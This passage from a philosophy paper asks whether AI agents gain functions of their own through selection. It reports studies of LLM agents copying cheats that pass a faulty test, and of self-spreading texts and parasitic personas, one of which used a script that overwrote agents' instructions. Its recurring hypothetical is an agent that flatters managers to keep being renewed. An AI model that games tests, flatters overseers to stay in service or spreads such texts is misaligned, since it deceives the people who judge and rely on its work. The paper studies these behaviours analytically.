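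A cheat's acceptance therefore explains part of its spread, but not all of it. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents permission, and that any cheat, accepted or not, shows them a method. The method is useful because every correct program fails the faulty test. Agents could also run the test themselves and discover that a cheat passed even if a reviewer had rejected it. To isolate imitation, one could show agents a cheat that breaks the rule but still fails the test. If they copied it as often as one that passes, success would not explain the copying.

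Vaid's largest experiment gives another reason to doubt that agents simply imitate what they see. Each agent in a network of 256 saw the unlabelled programs of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. If agents had copied a neighbour at random, cheating should have remained rare, because nearly all the programs were honest at first. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so having a cheater in the network was not enough to make others cheat.

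Agents sometimes cheated without having seen any cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% did so after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with only 2 of 314 agents whose record was empty. Some of the cheating in the networks may have begun this way. But the experiments with planted records show that seeing cheating can also cause an agent to cheat. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

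Where the record includes the check's verdicts, cheating arguably has the selected function of getting work accepted. Later cheats exist partly because the check accepted earlier ones, and honest programs, which it always rejected, did not spread in the same way. The agents who cheated wrote their own code, so they copied only the approach. This can still be copying in Millikan's sense, since what an agent did depended on what its teammate had done.

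Any such function has a very short history. Most of the experiments tested only one step of copying, from a planted cheat to the agent who saw it, and the teams that built up their own records worked for only three rounds. The habit of cheating also passed poorly from one agent to the next. Given a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A bookkeeping agent's memory file preserves the habit of writing notes much better than these notes preserved the habit of cheating.

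Under Garson's account, cheating would probably not have a function in these teams. Accepting one agent's work did not make the check less likely to accept another's, and no agent lost its place for being honest. Garson's conditions would be easier to meet if a company kept only agents whose work the check accepted and had room for only some of them.

It is also unclear whether the selection was undirected. The people who gave the instructions had forbidden cheating, so their wishes did not help it spread. But the agents often wrote that they were copying a cheat because they had seen in the record that it was accepted. Vaid warns that such explanations can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour. If the explanations are accurate, the agents chose the cheat for its effect and so directed the selection themselves. Even then, no outside designer would have supplied the function. Claude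 Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

### Which cases support step 1

| Case | What varies? | What gets copied? | Did the trait spread because of its effect? | Who controlled the selection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents' code | Code, with a new feature added | Yes for better code as a whole, less clear for single features | Designers |
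| Spiral personas | Prompts and descriptions of personas | Text that users share | Unknown, since the model and users' enthusiasm may explain it | Users, with OpenAI deciding which models were available |
| Self-spreading texts | Wording and themes | Text in agents' files | Probably for some later versions, mostly not for the shared themes | Researchers during breeding, no one for the later changes |
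| Cheating in teams | How agents deal with a faulty test | An approach to the problem | Partly, since acceptance increased copying | An automatic check and perhaps the agents themselves |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best evidence for step 1, but its selection was directed, so it doesn't support step 3. The later changes to self-spreading texts are the best candidates for traits that spread because of their effects without anyone choosing them. Vaid's experiments directly test whether a trait's success makes agents copy it, which the study of those texts did not do. The case would be stronger if one study followed copies in a single population over many rounds while varying whether the trait succeeds.

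### How strong is selection for persistence?

Researchers built the settings for all of these experiments. Among agents in ordinary use, selection for merely lasting or multiplying still seems weak. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading texts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and call the threat from such texts real but currently limited. After removing one large spam campaign from about 1.4 million posts published up to March 2026, they identified roughly 2,000 posts that seemed designed to get other agents to spread them.

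Nearly all the apparent successes came from one or a few accounts that posted repeatedly. Some other agents reposted the messages, but they stopped soon after the main accounts did. Activity lasted a little longer in one case, a mock religion, though people who found it amusing may have helped. One would expect the same pattern if an enthusiastic manager had been copying the renewal notes.

A rough calculation shows why a text can spread well in one setting and die out in another. If each meeting passes it on with probability p, the number of carriers grows only if each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents. That takes two meetings at the 55% rate in the experiments with pairs, but more than 20 at a rate of 5%. In a private copy of Moltbook, the researchers could not breed any text that spread from one agent's post to a second agent and then to a third. Their only partial success used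 an installation script that overwrote an agent's instructions, as an ordinary computer virus might.

Simple defences also work well at present. When agents' instructions included a short warning about self-spreading ideas, none of the more than 150 texts tried on one model got past the first new agent. Without a warning, resistance varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the texts on, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

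A more general reason to expect weak selection is that developers train new models instead of copying whichever old ones lasted longest, and copying a finished model's weights introduces almost no variation. This argument applies less well to memory files, prompts and messages, which agents and users can alter each time they pass them on. Selection for persistence could become stronger among these texts if agents exchange more of them and keep them for longer.

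Weak selection alone would not make step 1 fail, because on Kingsbury's view any selection is enough to give a trait a function. But most of the Moltbook posts did not start a line of copies, and selection can hardly act on a single repost that leads to no others.

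## Which thing has the function: the model, the prompt, the persona or the team

A function belongs to a trait, and the trait belongs to something that lasted or left copies because of that trait. When managers renew a bookkeeping agent, they keep its weights, its instructions and memory, any persona it enacts and perhaps its place in a team. According to step 4 of the argument, a function no designer supplied is a norm of the agent's own, so it matters whether it is the agent's success that explains the note.

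We can find out which thing has the function by comparing the agents that managers keep with those they drop, and by checking what passes to the copies. If all the bookkeeping agents run on the same weights, the weights can't explain why managers prefer some of them. The line in memory differs between agents and passes to their copies. But managers choose whole agents, so a line lasts only if its agent does. The note is therefore a trait of the agent, and the line works somewhat like a gene for it.

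### What counts as a copy

Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that reproduces only by copying its weight file cannot evolve, because the copies are exact and no new variants appear. Selection can still act on variants that already exist. If half the fleet ran on one model and half on another, managers might renew one half more often, and the trait that made the difference could acquire a function.

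New variants appear when developers build one model from another. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as organisms and gradient descent as their development. On this view, a model has descendants if a developer fine-tunes it or trains a successor on its output (distillation).

Distillation copies some traits much better than others. Hintze trained a small language model to recite a program, then trained a blank network of the same design on text the first model had written and on the program itself. After two billion tokens, the new model could recite the program almost perfectly, but it had recovered only about a third of the first model's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Millikan defines a copy with respect to particular properties, so a distilled model can inherit a behavior from the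 first model without inheriting most of its knowledge.

A trait can also stay in a lineage without selection for it. In another of Hintze's experiments, very small models passed on 100 questions and answers that made no difference to their success. After 300 rounds of copying, 26 of the lines contained errors, but the lineage could still answer 84 of the questions. A habit shared by every agent in a lineage may therefore be there only because nothing has disrupted it yet.

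Agents inherit instructions and memory as text. Pilgrim and colleagues could trace every agent in their simulated market back to one of twenty founders, because each newcomer received a reworded version of its parent's instructions. When agents paid for tokens, the final population descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs. When the researchers removed agents at random, an average of 6.7 founding lines survived. Unlike most biological inheritance, memory also passes on what an agent learned during its service. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* calls such inheritance Lamarckian.

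The running agent is harder to identify. Philosophers face a similar difficulty when they ask which part of an AI system, if any, might have a mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) favor the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in a single conversation, because later steps draw on many stored results from earlier ones as well as on the transcript. They argue against choosing a piece of hardware, since successive steps of one conversation may run in different cities and one processor may serve many conversations.

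A virtual instance ends with its conversation, so it can't be what managers renew from month to month. The bookkeeping agent consists of many conversations linked by a memory file, and it can survive a change of model. It is closer to what the philosopher David Chalmers calls a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the context of the last. A unit of selection doesn't need to have a mind, so Beckmann and Butlin's argument against threads as candidates for minds doesn't rule out threads as units of selection.

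Personas are also candidates, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. Some personas have a basis in the weights, so copying the weights passes them on. For example, training a model to write insecure code can give it a malicious character in unrelated conversations. Other personas, including many that Lopez documented, are passed on through text that leads a model to adopt them again.

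*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) proposes a different unit, a fixed amount of computing power enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model counts as several individuals, and a lineage consists of individuals that share a heritable policy, such as a model family. This may be a good way to measure how much computing power AI uses. But it would put the whole bookkeeping fleet in one lineage, so it could not show the notes spreading.

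| Candidate | How a new one arises | Could winning renewals be a function of its traits? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone copies the file or trains a successor | Only if models differ in their tendency to write notes |
| Instructions and memory | Someone copies or rewrites the text | Yes, for the line that produces the note |
| Persona | Its text or its model's weights pass on | Only if the persona's character wins the renewals |
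| Single conversation | A job begins | No, because it ends before the renewal |
| Agent | A manager copies its files | Yes, for the habit of writing notes |
| Team | Someone founds a team on the pattern of another | Only if renewal decisions concern whole teams |

### When an agent rewrites the text in its own words

When someone copies a file, the new line is clearly a copy. This is less clear if the company has a language model condense each memory before anyone copies it. The model might turn "End each report by saying how useful you have been" into "Close by reminding the client of the value you added," which shares almost no words with the original.

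A condensed line can still be a copy of the old line in Millikan's sense, provided it would have been different if the old line had been. Millikan (1998), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, adds that copying can be indirect, as when one person trains another, and that the copied pattern can be very abstract. Chess, for example, can be played by postcard, and Wilfrid Sellars once suggested playing it with cars as pieces and Texas counties as squares. Millikan (1995) also notes that speakers usually reproduce words and grammatical forms, not whole sentences. The condensed line can therefore copy the old instruction without copying the old sentence.

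The company could test where the self-praise comes from by replacing the original line with an instruction to thank the client. If the condensed version then contains that instruction, the content comes from the original. If it still contains an instruction to self-praise, the praise comes from the model that rewrote it.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks the second kind of result is common in human culture. He argues in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that a chain of causes can link very similar items without the kind of inheritance that a theory of cultural replicators needs. In his contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), he explains that people often produce items of the same type without copying earlier ones, because shared biases lead them to the same result. For example, people keep choosing round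 numbers because they are easy to remember. Sperber calls such results cultural attractors.

Language models may have attractors of their own. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67% as the model rewrote the instructions. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but it could also mean that the model tends to add requests for careful work. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) distinguish change in a population from change by selection, and treat replication as a narrower case still. A habit that became common only because every rewrite moved towards it would have no direct proper function.

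Sperber's objection shows that resemblance between paraphrases is weak evidence of copying, but it does not refute Millikan, because her definition already excludes items that would have been the same whatever came before them. Some parts of a text may also be copied while others are not. Suppose that condensed versions ask for a note only if the original did, but always ask for praise, even if the original asked for thanks. Then the instruction to write a note is copied, while the model adds the request for praise itself each time. The instruction to write a note could still have the function of winning renewals, since earlier instructions spread by leading the model to flatter managers.

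Deciding when a paraphrase becomes a different trait is part of a wider problem about classifying traits, which Nanay raises against the account. Even identical wording doesn't guarantee that two phrases are the same trait. According to *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?*, the same linguistic form can belong to several lineages, because speakers copy its use in a context and not just the form. Millikan's example is raising a hand, which may copy earlier votes or earlier requests to speak. Similarly, two agents might both write "Thank you for your business", one because its ancestors won renewals with that phrase and the other because it copied an old invoice.

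### When functions conflict

A single act can have conflicting functions. Millikan imagines someone who says "Open the door" only to make the listener set off a booby trap above it. The words have the function of getting the door opened because people have used them that way. The speaker's intention gives the utterance a second function, setting off the trap, which the listener could fulfil without getting the door open.

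Something similar can happen with a persona. Suppose one of the bookkeeping agents acquires a line of memory that makes it play a lonely character, which tells clients it wants friendship and asks them to paste its text into their other agents. This distracts the agent from the accounts, so managers renew only 50% of the agents that carry the line, compared with 60% of the rest. While the line is rare, ten carriers fall to five on average, and copying brings them back up to about eight. If clients then paste the line into three more agents, the next round starts with about eleven carriers, so the line spreads even though it makes each agent less likely to stay in service.

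After many such rounds, the line has the function of getting people to paste it elsewhere. The agent's habits of checking totals and matching invoices have the function of keeping good accounts, because managers kept the agents whose accounts were good. The first function explains why the line is present and the second explains why the habits are, so there is no need to decide which is the real purpose. The persona says it wants friendship, which is neither function, and this stated aim may explain only how the line persuades clients.

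According to *Persona Parasitology*, the 2026 follow-up to Lopez's work, a persona might sincerely want peaceful coexistence even though the text behind it was selected for spreading aggressively. What the persona sincerely wants therefore doesn't show what the text's function is. The text might even spread better if its persona suffered or appeared to.

How much the text's success conflicts with the success of others depends on how it spreads. *Persona Parasitology* predicts milder effects on users when a persona relies on a long relationship with them, since it depends on their coming back. If it spreads through manifestos that end up in the training data of later models, the user only has to post them. But patterns of text can mix freely, so their lineages may be much less distinct than those of biological parasites.

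Unlike the lonely persona, the renewal note doesn't spread separately from its agent. Managers copy the line about closing notes only with the rest of the agent's memory, so the line can't multiply while harming its agent. Attributing the note's function to the agent is therefore more plausible than attributing the lonely persona's function to the agent that carries it. If clients began pasting the line into other agents, the case would be less clear.

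### Selection among agents in teams

Selection within the fleet does not give the fleet a function. The notes spread because agents with notes did better than agents without them, not because fleets full of note-writers did better than other fleets. Teams seem more likely than the fleet to have functions, because belonging to a good team can help an agent succeed.

Suppose the company puts twenty agents into two teams of ten. Sharers pass useful client records to their teammates, while hoarders keep records to themselves. Team A has 8 sharers and 2 hoarders, and team B has 2 sharers and 8 hoarders. In each round, a hoarder leaves 1 + 2p copies, where p is the fraction of sharers in its team. A sharer leaves 0.2 fewer copies than a hoarder in the same team because sharing takes time. The copies replace the original agents and stay in the same team.

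| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Copies left by each sharer | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 on average |
| Copies left by each hoarder | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 on average |
| Sharers after one round | 19.2 of 24.4 (78.7%) | 2.4 of 13.6 (17.6%) | 21.6 of 38 (56.8%) |

In each team, a hoarder leaves more copies than a sharer, yet sharers become a larger fraction of all agents because most of them belong to the team that grows faster. Each sharer adds 0.2 copies to every member of its team, including itself. Sharing also reduces its own copies by 0.2, so only its nine teammates gain overall. Sharing spreads because those teammates are mostly sharers too. If this continues, an agent's habit of sharing can have the function of helping its teammates leave copies.

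If the teams never mix, sharers would reach about 70% of all agents after five rounds and then decline, because almost every agent would by then belong to team A, where hoarders do better. To maintain sharing, the company would have to keep forming new teams in which sharers mostly work with other sharers.

The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two kinds of multilevel selection, which is selection involving both individuals and groups. In the first kind, a group's fitness is the number of new individuals its members leave. In the second, it is the number of new groups it produces. Team A has a fitness of 24.4 by the first measure and team B has 13.6, but neither has produced a new team. No trait has become more common among teams, so this history gives no function to a team as such, even if we describe the result as team A outperforming team B.

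*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes selection of the first kind. In its simulations, 512 users choose a model and a general attitude for their AI assistants, which then play games about shared resources in temporary groups of 4 or 64. Less successful users tend to copy the choice of assistant made by more successful ones. The groups affect how well each assistant does, but users don't copy whole groups.

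For a team's own traits to have functions, teams would have to produce new teams that resemble them. Suppose the company copies whole teams, including their roles and their rules for handing over work. In some teams, a second agent checks every ledger, and these teams lose fewer clients, so the company copies them more often. Checking spreads among teams because it prevents mistakes, so preventing mistakes is its function. The trait belongs to the team, since it depends on how two agents work together. If the company instead mixed copies of agents from different teams to form each new one, the trait would not be passed on. On Garson's account, though, checking could have a function even if teams never produced new teams, as long as the teams that checked their ledgers outlasted rivals that drew on the same budget.

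### New individuals from within a lineage

Teams that reproduced as wholes would be evolutionary individuals, as multicellular animals are. Biologists usually explain how new individuals originate by saying that separate lineages joined. The complex cell, for example, began as a partnership between two microbes. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes another possible route, in which a lineage produces a new component and later generations inherit it as part of a larger whole.

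Most of what lineages produce does not lead to this. Tools and languages change how people live without making a person and a tool into one reproducing unit. A component can also escape. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils descend from the cells of a devil, but they now pass from one animal to another and evolve as a population of their own. Rainey considers three ways in which AI, another human product, might become involved in human evolution:

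- AI systems could shape the conditions under which people live and reproduce, without reproducing themselves.
- AI systems could evolve as separate lineages and then form lasting partnerships with people.
- Children could inherit AI systems derived from those of their parents, so that the pair of human and AI would have offspring of its own.

Only the last two could produce a new individual, and Rainey thinks the third is the clearest case of a new individual arising from within a lineage. He puts today's language models in the first group because he regards retraining as a way for a system to persist and improve without having descendants. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* counts retrained models as descendants. If a retrained model is the same system in a new state, its traits need a history of outlasting rivals to have functions,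 as on Garson's account. If it is a descendant, its traits can also have functions by Millikan's definition.

Rainey's example of a business is closer to the bookkeeping fleet. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were all in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system to a new place, where it would recruit new staff and produce a similar firm. Competition would then favour firms that left many descendants like themselves, and Rainey expects such firms to select and train people to comply with the system.

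Producing the first AI systems would not guarantee humans a leading role in such a unit. Rainey compares humans to the microbe that became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes and is controlled by the nucleus. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarizes an earlier proposal by Rainey and Michael Hochberg in which humans might provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

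These scenarios are speculative, but they show how a trait's function could depend on the level of selection. If bookkeeping firms reproduced in this way, the renewal note could still have the function of keeping an agent in service. But firms whose managers fell for it would keep worse bookkeepers and might leave fewer descendants than firms whose managers ignored it.

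## What it means for a function to be derived

According to step 4 of the argument, a function that no designer supplied is a norm of the agent's own. The renewal note seems a good candidate, since nobody chose it for its effect and it helps the agent that writes it stay in service. But "supplied" and "own" can each mean several things, and philosophers have argued over them for decades in debating whether trees, and therefore perhaps cars, have purposes of their own.

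### Two senses of "intrinsic"

People often call a purpose intrinsic when they think it is a thing's own. This can mean that the purpose depends only on the thing's present make-up, so an exact duplicate would have it too. It can also mean that the purpose does not derive from anyone else's purposes. A heart's function of pumping blood is intrinsic only in the second sense, because it depends on what earlier hearts did but not on anyone's plans.

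On the selected-effects account, no function depends only on a thing's present make-up. John Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, imagines throwing some gears over his shoulder while he searches a box for a tool. By chance they land in the arrangement of a clock. Basl denies that the result is a clock, because it does not have the purpose of telling the time, and failing to wind it would frustrate nothing. Function also depends on history in Garson's version of the account, where a synapse gets its function from its own past instead of its ancestors'. If a thing's own norms had to depend only on its present make-up, selection could not give a root or bacterium a norm of its own. That might be a reason to reject the account, but it is not a reason to treat AI agents differently from organisms.

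The two senses are easy to confuse. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, follows Aristotle in holding that natural things contain the source of their own characteristic changes. An oak grows and reproduces by nature. A bed burns because it is made of wood, and it will not become a bed again unless somebody rebuilds it. Fourie treats advanced AI systems as complicated artefacts like the bed, whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment, even if the systems have feedback loops and can modify themselves.

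A selected-effects theorist can accept only the half of this contrast that says makers and users imposed the AI system's ends, while nobody imposed the oak's. The oak's ends do not come from within it, since they depend on what earlier oaks and their rivals did. Fourie also allows for behaviour that nobody imposed, which arises by chance when training, user requests and the conditions of deployment interact. The first renewal note fits that description, but later ones exist because of their effect on managers.

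### Taylor and Varner on organisms and machines

Biocentrists hold that every living thing can be benefited or harmed, even if it feels nothing. Many argue that organisms have parts with functions, and that whatever helps those parts perform their functions is good for the organism. Critics reply that a car has such parts too, so one could benefit a car too. Biocentrists therefore need to show how the purposes of organisms differ from those of machines.

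In his 1986 book *Respect for Nature*, quoted in Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Paul Taylor calls a machine's goals "derivative" and a living thing's "original". The lecture notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* give the example of a car that "needs" oil, where the need is really the owner's. Taylor also considers a guided missile's goals derivative, although it steers itself towards a target.

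In 1998, Gary Varner held that natural selection gives organs their functions, that human intentions give artefacts theirs, and that only functions from natural selection give a thing interests. Moosavi objects that Varner never explains why the kind of selection should matter to whether something can be harmed.

Under both proposals, accurate accounts would not be a bookkeeping agent's own end, since the company built the agent to produce them. The renewal note is a less clear case. We can't apply Taylor's contrast to it until we know what makes a goal derivative. How Varner's proposal applies depends on whether "natural" selection includes a process in which managers make every decision without choosing any of the notes.

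### Two ways of being derivative

Basl and another philosopher, Ronald Sandler, complained that Taylor's word was unclear and separated two things it might mean:

- **Explanatory derivativeness:** We can explain why the thing has this end only by citing something outside it.
- **Use derivativeness:** The thing exists because it serves somebody else's purpose.

A clock is derivative in both ways. We have to mention the clockmaker's intentions to explain why its parts work together to show the time, and the clockmaker made it for people to use.

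Explanatory derivativeness, taken broadly, does not distinguish machines from organisms. To explain why poison ivy produces a protective irritant, we have to mention the animals that would otherwise have eaten it. Every function that comes from selection has this kind of explanation, because selection always involves an environment and competitors.

A narrower version counts an end as derivative only if we have to cite somebody else's intentions to explain it. This still doesn't divide the cases cleanly. Barnyard grass came to look like rice partly because farmers wanted to clear their paddies, although they never wanted the resemblance. In the same way, the renewal note spread partly because managers wanted good bookkeepers. We therefore need a still narrower version, which requires that somebody intended the end itself.

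Use derivativeness must also be limited to things that were made in order to be used. Clownfish and sea anemones benefit each other, and each has some of its features because of the other, but neither made the other in order to use it. People make artefacts to use them, and they made the bookkeeping agents for the same reason, so the agents are use-derivative wherever their notes came from.

### Cases that separate the explanation from the owner

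Basl and Sandler argue that neither kind of derivativeness prevents an end from being a thing's own. In one of their examples, parents choose genes and surroundings that will make their child want to be a musician. The child grows up wanting this very much and works towards it. The goal is her own even though her parents' intentions explain why she has it.

Other examples are organisms that people bred for their own use. Breeders produced some dogs to herd sheep and others to catch rats, but breaking such a dog's leg would still be bad for the dog as well as its owner. Growers have bred blueberry bushes for larger harvests and better fruit. Alkaline soil slows the bushes' growth and makes them more prone to disease, which seems bad for the bushes even if nobody wants the berries.

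Basl and Sandler also describe a minimal organism, which engineers have reduced to the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. Without nutrients, it becomes less able to do these things. Basl and Sandler do not think the designers' intention that it have those ends is enough reason to deny that losing nutrients is bad for it.

The philosopher Sune Holm used a similar case against Varner. Holm imagined Arto, an organism that engineers build only to maintain itself and reproduce. Arto might match a natural organism in every detail. On Varner's view, only the natural organism would have an interest in its membrane continuing to filter, because natural selection did not produce Arto. Holm concluded that interests should be based on how an organism maintains itself now. In *Teleology and biocentrism* (2017), Holm also criticizes Basl and Sandler for relying on selection and examines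 the organizational account as an alternative.

Basl replies that Holm's example is an objection only to requiring that the selection be natural. Design is also a selection process, so Arto's membrane has the function of filtering because its designers chose it to filter. On this account, Arto and its natural double have the same ends, but a third copy that formed by chance would still have none, like the accidental clock.

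### What the cases prove

The musician's goal is her own because she wants it, even though somebody else's intentions explain why she has it. This refutes the general rule that an end can't be a thing's own if it has that kind of explanation. But if the bookkeeping agents have no wants, we can't learn from her case what would make an end theirs.

The sheepdog example shows that something made for use can also have ends of its own. The dog can feel pain, and it needs sound legs, a need far older than sheepdogs. But the example does not show that herding, the end for which breeders made it, is one of the dog's own ends. Likewise, poor growth is a problem for any bush, bred or wild, but it is much less obvious that a blueberry bush suffers a setback if its fruit is less tasty than the grower hoped.

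The minimal organism is a better test because its designers intended every end it has. But ordinary organisms have the same ends, such as self-repair, which may be why it is natural to attribute them to the organism itself. Suppose the designers added a gene that made the organism glow in water containing arsenic. If it failed to glow, the designers' detector would have failed, but it is hard to see how the organism would be worse off. Only self-repair looks like the organism's own end, even though the designers' intentions explain both self-repair and the glow in the same way.

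In an example that Boorse devised against Wright, a man kicks a barking dog and breaks its leg to cause it pain. Basl and Sandler deny that a single kick with this intention gives the fracture a function, just as using a laptop to hold a door open doesn't make that the laptop's function. But they accept that if researchers broke the legs of a group of dogs to study pain in the brain, the fractures would have the function of causing pain. Each dog would then have a feature whose function is plainly not one of the dog's own ends.

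| End | Did anyone intend it? | Did people make the thing for their own use? | Is it the thing's own end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing music (the child) | Yes | No | Yes, because she wants it |
| Sound legs (a sheepdog) | Not originally | Yes | Yes |
| Self-repair (the minimal organism) | Yes | Possibly | Yes, according to Basl and Sandler |
| Glowing near arsenic (the altered organism) | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
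| Causing pain (a fracture in a laboratory dog) | Yes | Yes, in the case of the fracture | Not the dog's |
| Accurate accounts (a bookkeeping agent) | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Winning renewals by flattery (a bookkeeping agent) | No | Yes | Disputed |

The answers in the two middle columns do not determine the answer in the last, because where an end came from doesn't settle whose it is. Basl and Sandler are therefore right that we can't conclude an end belongs to the designer just because it was designed, but we can't conclude that it belongs to the thing designed either.

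### Ends that exist only in relation to someone else

Moosavi thinks Taylor was right about machines and Basl and Sandler missed the sense of "derivative" that matters. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what we want from it. Without any connection to our ends, the car could still do all three, but none of them would be what it is supposed to do. The car's function depends on our ends constitutively, meaning that our ends are part of what makes carrying people one of the car's ends.

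A single animal can have ends of both kinds. Breeders gave Merino sheep long wool that suits the textile industry. On Moosavi's view, producing that wool is a derivative end, while the sheep's survival, growth and reproduction would be ends even if nobody wanted the wool. On the same view, the glowing organism's darkness counts as a failure only because the engineers wanted to detect arsenic.

One way to apply Moosavi's test is to imagine the world without human beings. A lion would still have its ends. Basl and Sandler think rusting would still be bad for cars, whereas Moosavi thinks a car would have no ends. But this version of the test is misleading for the bookkeeping agents, because managers are part of the environment in which notes work. Flowers similarly need bees, and nobody concludes that attracting bees is an end that flowers borrow from bees. The test should keep people in the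 imagined world but exclude their purposes as a reason for calling something an end.

With that change, the agents' two ends have different sources. Accurate accounts matter because clients and the company want them, so an agent that stopped producing them would be failing by the clients' and company's standard. On the selected-effects account, the note has the function of winning renewals because earlier notes won them, whether or not anyone finds that useful. In Moosavi's sense, that function is therefore not derived from the company's ends. However, Moosavi's own theory of function requires somebody to benefit, so applying it would first require settling whether a bookkeeping agent can benefit.

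### Whether ownership requires undirected selection

If designed ends can be a thing's own, ownership doesn't require undirected selection. Two agents might write the same note. One inherited it from ancestors whose managers never realized it influenced them. The other received it from the rental company, which had tested fifty notes and installed the most effective one. Both notes affect the reader in the same way, and both agents are equally likely to lose their places if the note stops working. If winning renewals is the first agent's own end, the notes' different origins don't show that it isn't the second agent's too.

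The first note serves the company, as the second does, because the company earns money from every renewal and made both agents for its own use. The difference is that the company wanted the second note to have this effect, and the musician's parents wanted something similar.

A strict rule like Varner's would also make ownership depend on odd details of selection history. Holm noted that if Arto's descendants varied in useful ways, natural selection among them would give their parts functions. On Varner's view, the lineage would then gain interests, even if its later members did nothing that Arto had not done. Similarly, a note that the company installed might begin as the company's end and become the agents' own after enough rounds of undirected selection, even if its wording stayed the same.

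This result weakens one objection to the argument and also weakens the argument itself. Even if an algorithm's goals always come from a programmer or another living agent, as Jaeger holds, the musician example shows that this doesn't prove the goals belong to somebody else. But the same reasoning makes the absence of a designer poor evidence that the goals are the algorithm's own. Much of step 3 was spent establishing that nobody had chosen the notes for their effect, which doesn't settle the question of ownership.

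Basl accepts a more radical conclusion, that both organisms and artefacts have non-derivative interests. An agent would then have ends of its own as soon as the company designed it, and the argument from selection would be unnecessary. If a theory implies that a clock or a kitchen knife has ends of its own, most participants in the debate take that as a sign that the theory is wrong.

### Three candidates for an AI system's purpose

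A question about the purpose of an AI system also arises in the philosophy of language. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a score of 550. They want to know what makes this output a claim about Lucie, and one possible answer is that some part of the system has the function of making such claims. That requires a view about where the system's purposes come from. They list three possibilities without choosing between them:

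- The purposes come from the designers' intentions.
- They come from whatever promotes the AI system's own survival, or its nearest equivalent to survival.
- They belong to the human and the AI system together, as a single larger whole.

Each kind of purpose leads to a different assessment of the renewal note. Judged by the designers' intentions, the note is an irrelevant addition to a bookkeeping report. If staying in service is the equivalent of survival, the note serves its purpose. For the agent and its manager as a pair, it may be a fault, because it leads the manager to judge the work less accurately. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing whichever kind of purpose would let people learn most from the system's output. That may be a good rule for interpreting a credit score, but we can't use it to determine which purposes are the system's own, because the answer would depend on what is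 useful to the interpreters.

Another of their examples shows that saying the designers supplied a purpose can mean very little. A programmer first trains a network to predict which loans will go unpaid, then changes the training so that expensive mistakes count for more. Finally, the programmer lets the network approve and reject loans, with the bank's overall financial health as the only feedback. Profits rise, but the programmer no longer knows which features of an application determine the network's decisions.

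Saying that an AI system for assessing loans looks for loans that improve the bank's health would be unhelpful. Cappelen and Dever compare it to a human adviser who gives that answer when asked about his method. He must be looking for some more specific property, and the bank's health is his reason for looking for it. Similarly, a designer can set the general goal that explains a trait without knowing what the trait itself is for. The managers' wish for good bookkeepers helps to explain why agents write notes, but it does not follow that the notes are aimed at good bookkeeping.

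### Whether undirected selection is enough

Step 4 claims that a function is the agent's own whenever no designer supplied it. This holds only if undirected selection is enough to make a function the agent's own, and the philosopher Mark Bedau's example of clay crystals suggests that it isn't. Moosavi reports that Bedau argued that the simple crystals that form clay can meet the conditions for natural selection. Nobody directs this process, yet few people would say that a crystal whose features failed to help it spread had fallen short of a norm of its own. A selected-effects theorist could accept that some feature of the crystals has a function in Garson's thin sense, but this would be a standard with no obvious owner.

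Undirected selection gave eyes the function of seeing, but the animal needs to see, and the eyes gain nothing from it. In *A trilemma for teleological individualism*, Basl (2017) disputes biocentrists' usual assumption that selection makes the whole organism the owner of such functions. He argues that this holds only if individual organisms are the sole units of selection, which none of the three main kinds of theory about those units supports. For example, if selection really operates at several levels, genes and groups have as good a claim to the resulting ends as organisms do.

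Step 4 makes a similar leap from "not the designer's" to "the agent's own". This inference would be valid if the designer and the agent were the only possible owners. But the lonely persona's function is better attributed to the text than to the agent that carries it, and a function might not belong to anything that can own a norm, as with the crystals.

The renewal note avoids the first difficulty because it spreads only when its agent does well, but the second difficulty remains. Although a bookkeeping agent that loses its place has stopped running, nothing in the history of the notes so far shows that this is a failure for the agent, any more than crumbling is a failure for a crystal.

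## Dennett's argument that human purposes are derived too

Step 4 of the argument relies on a contrast between norms that are an agent's own and norms derived from somebody else. Daniel Dennett denied that this contrast separates humans from their machines, because he thought human purposes were also derived, from natural selection.

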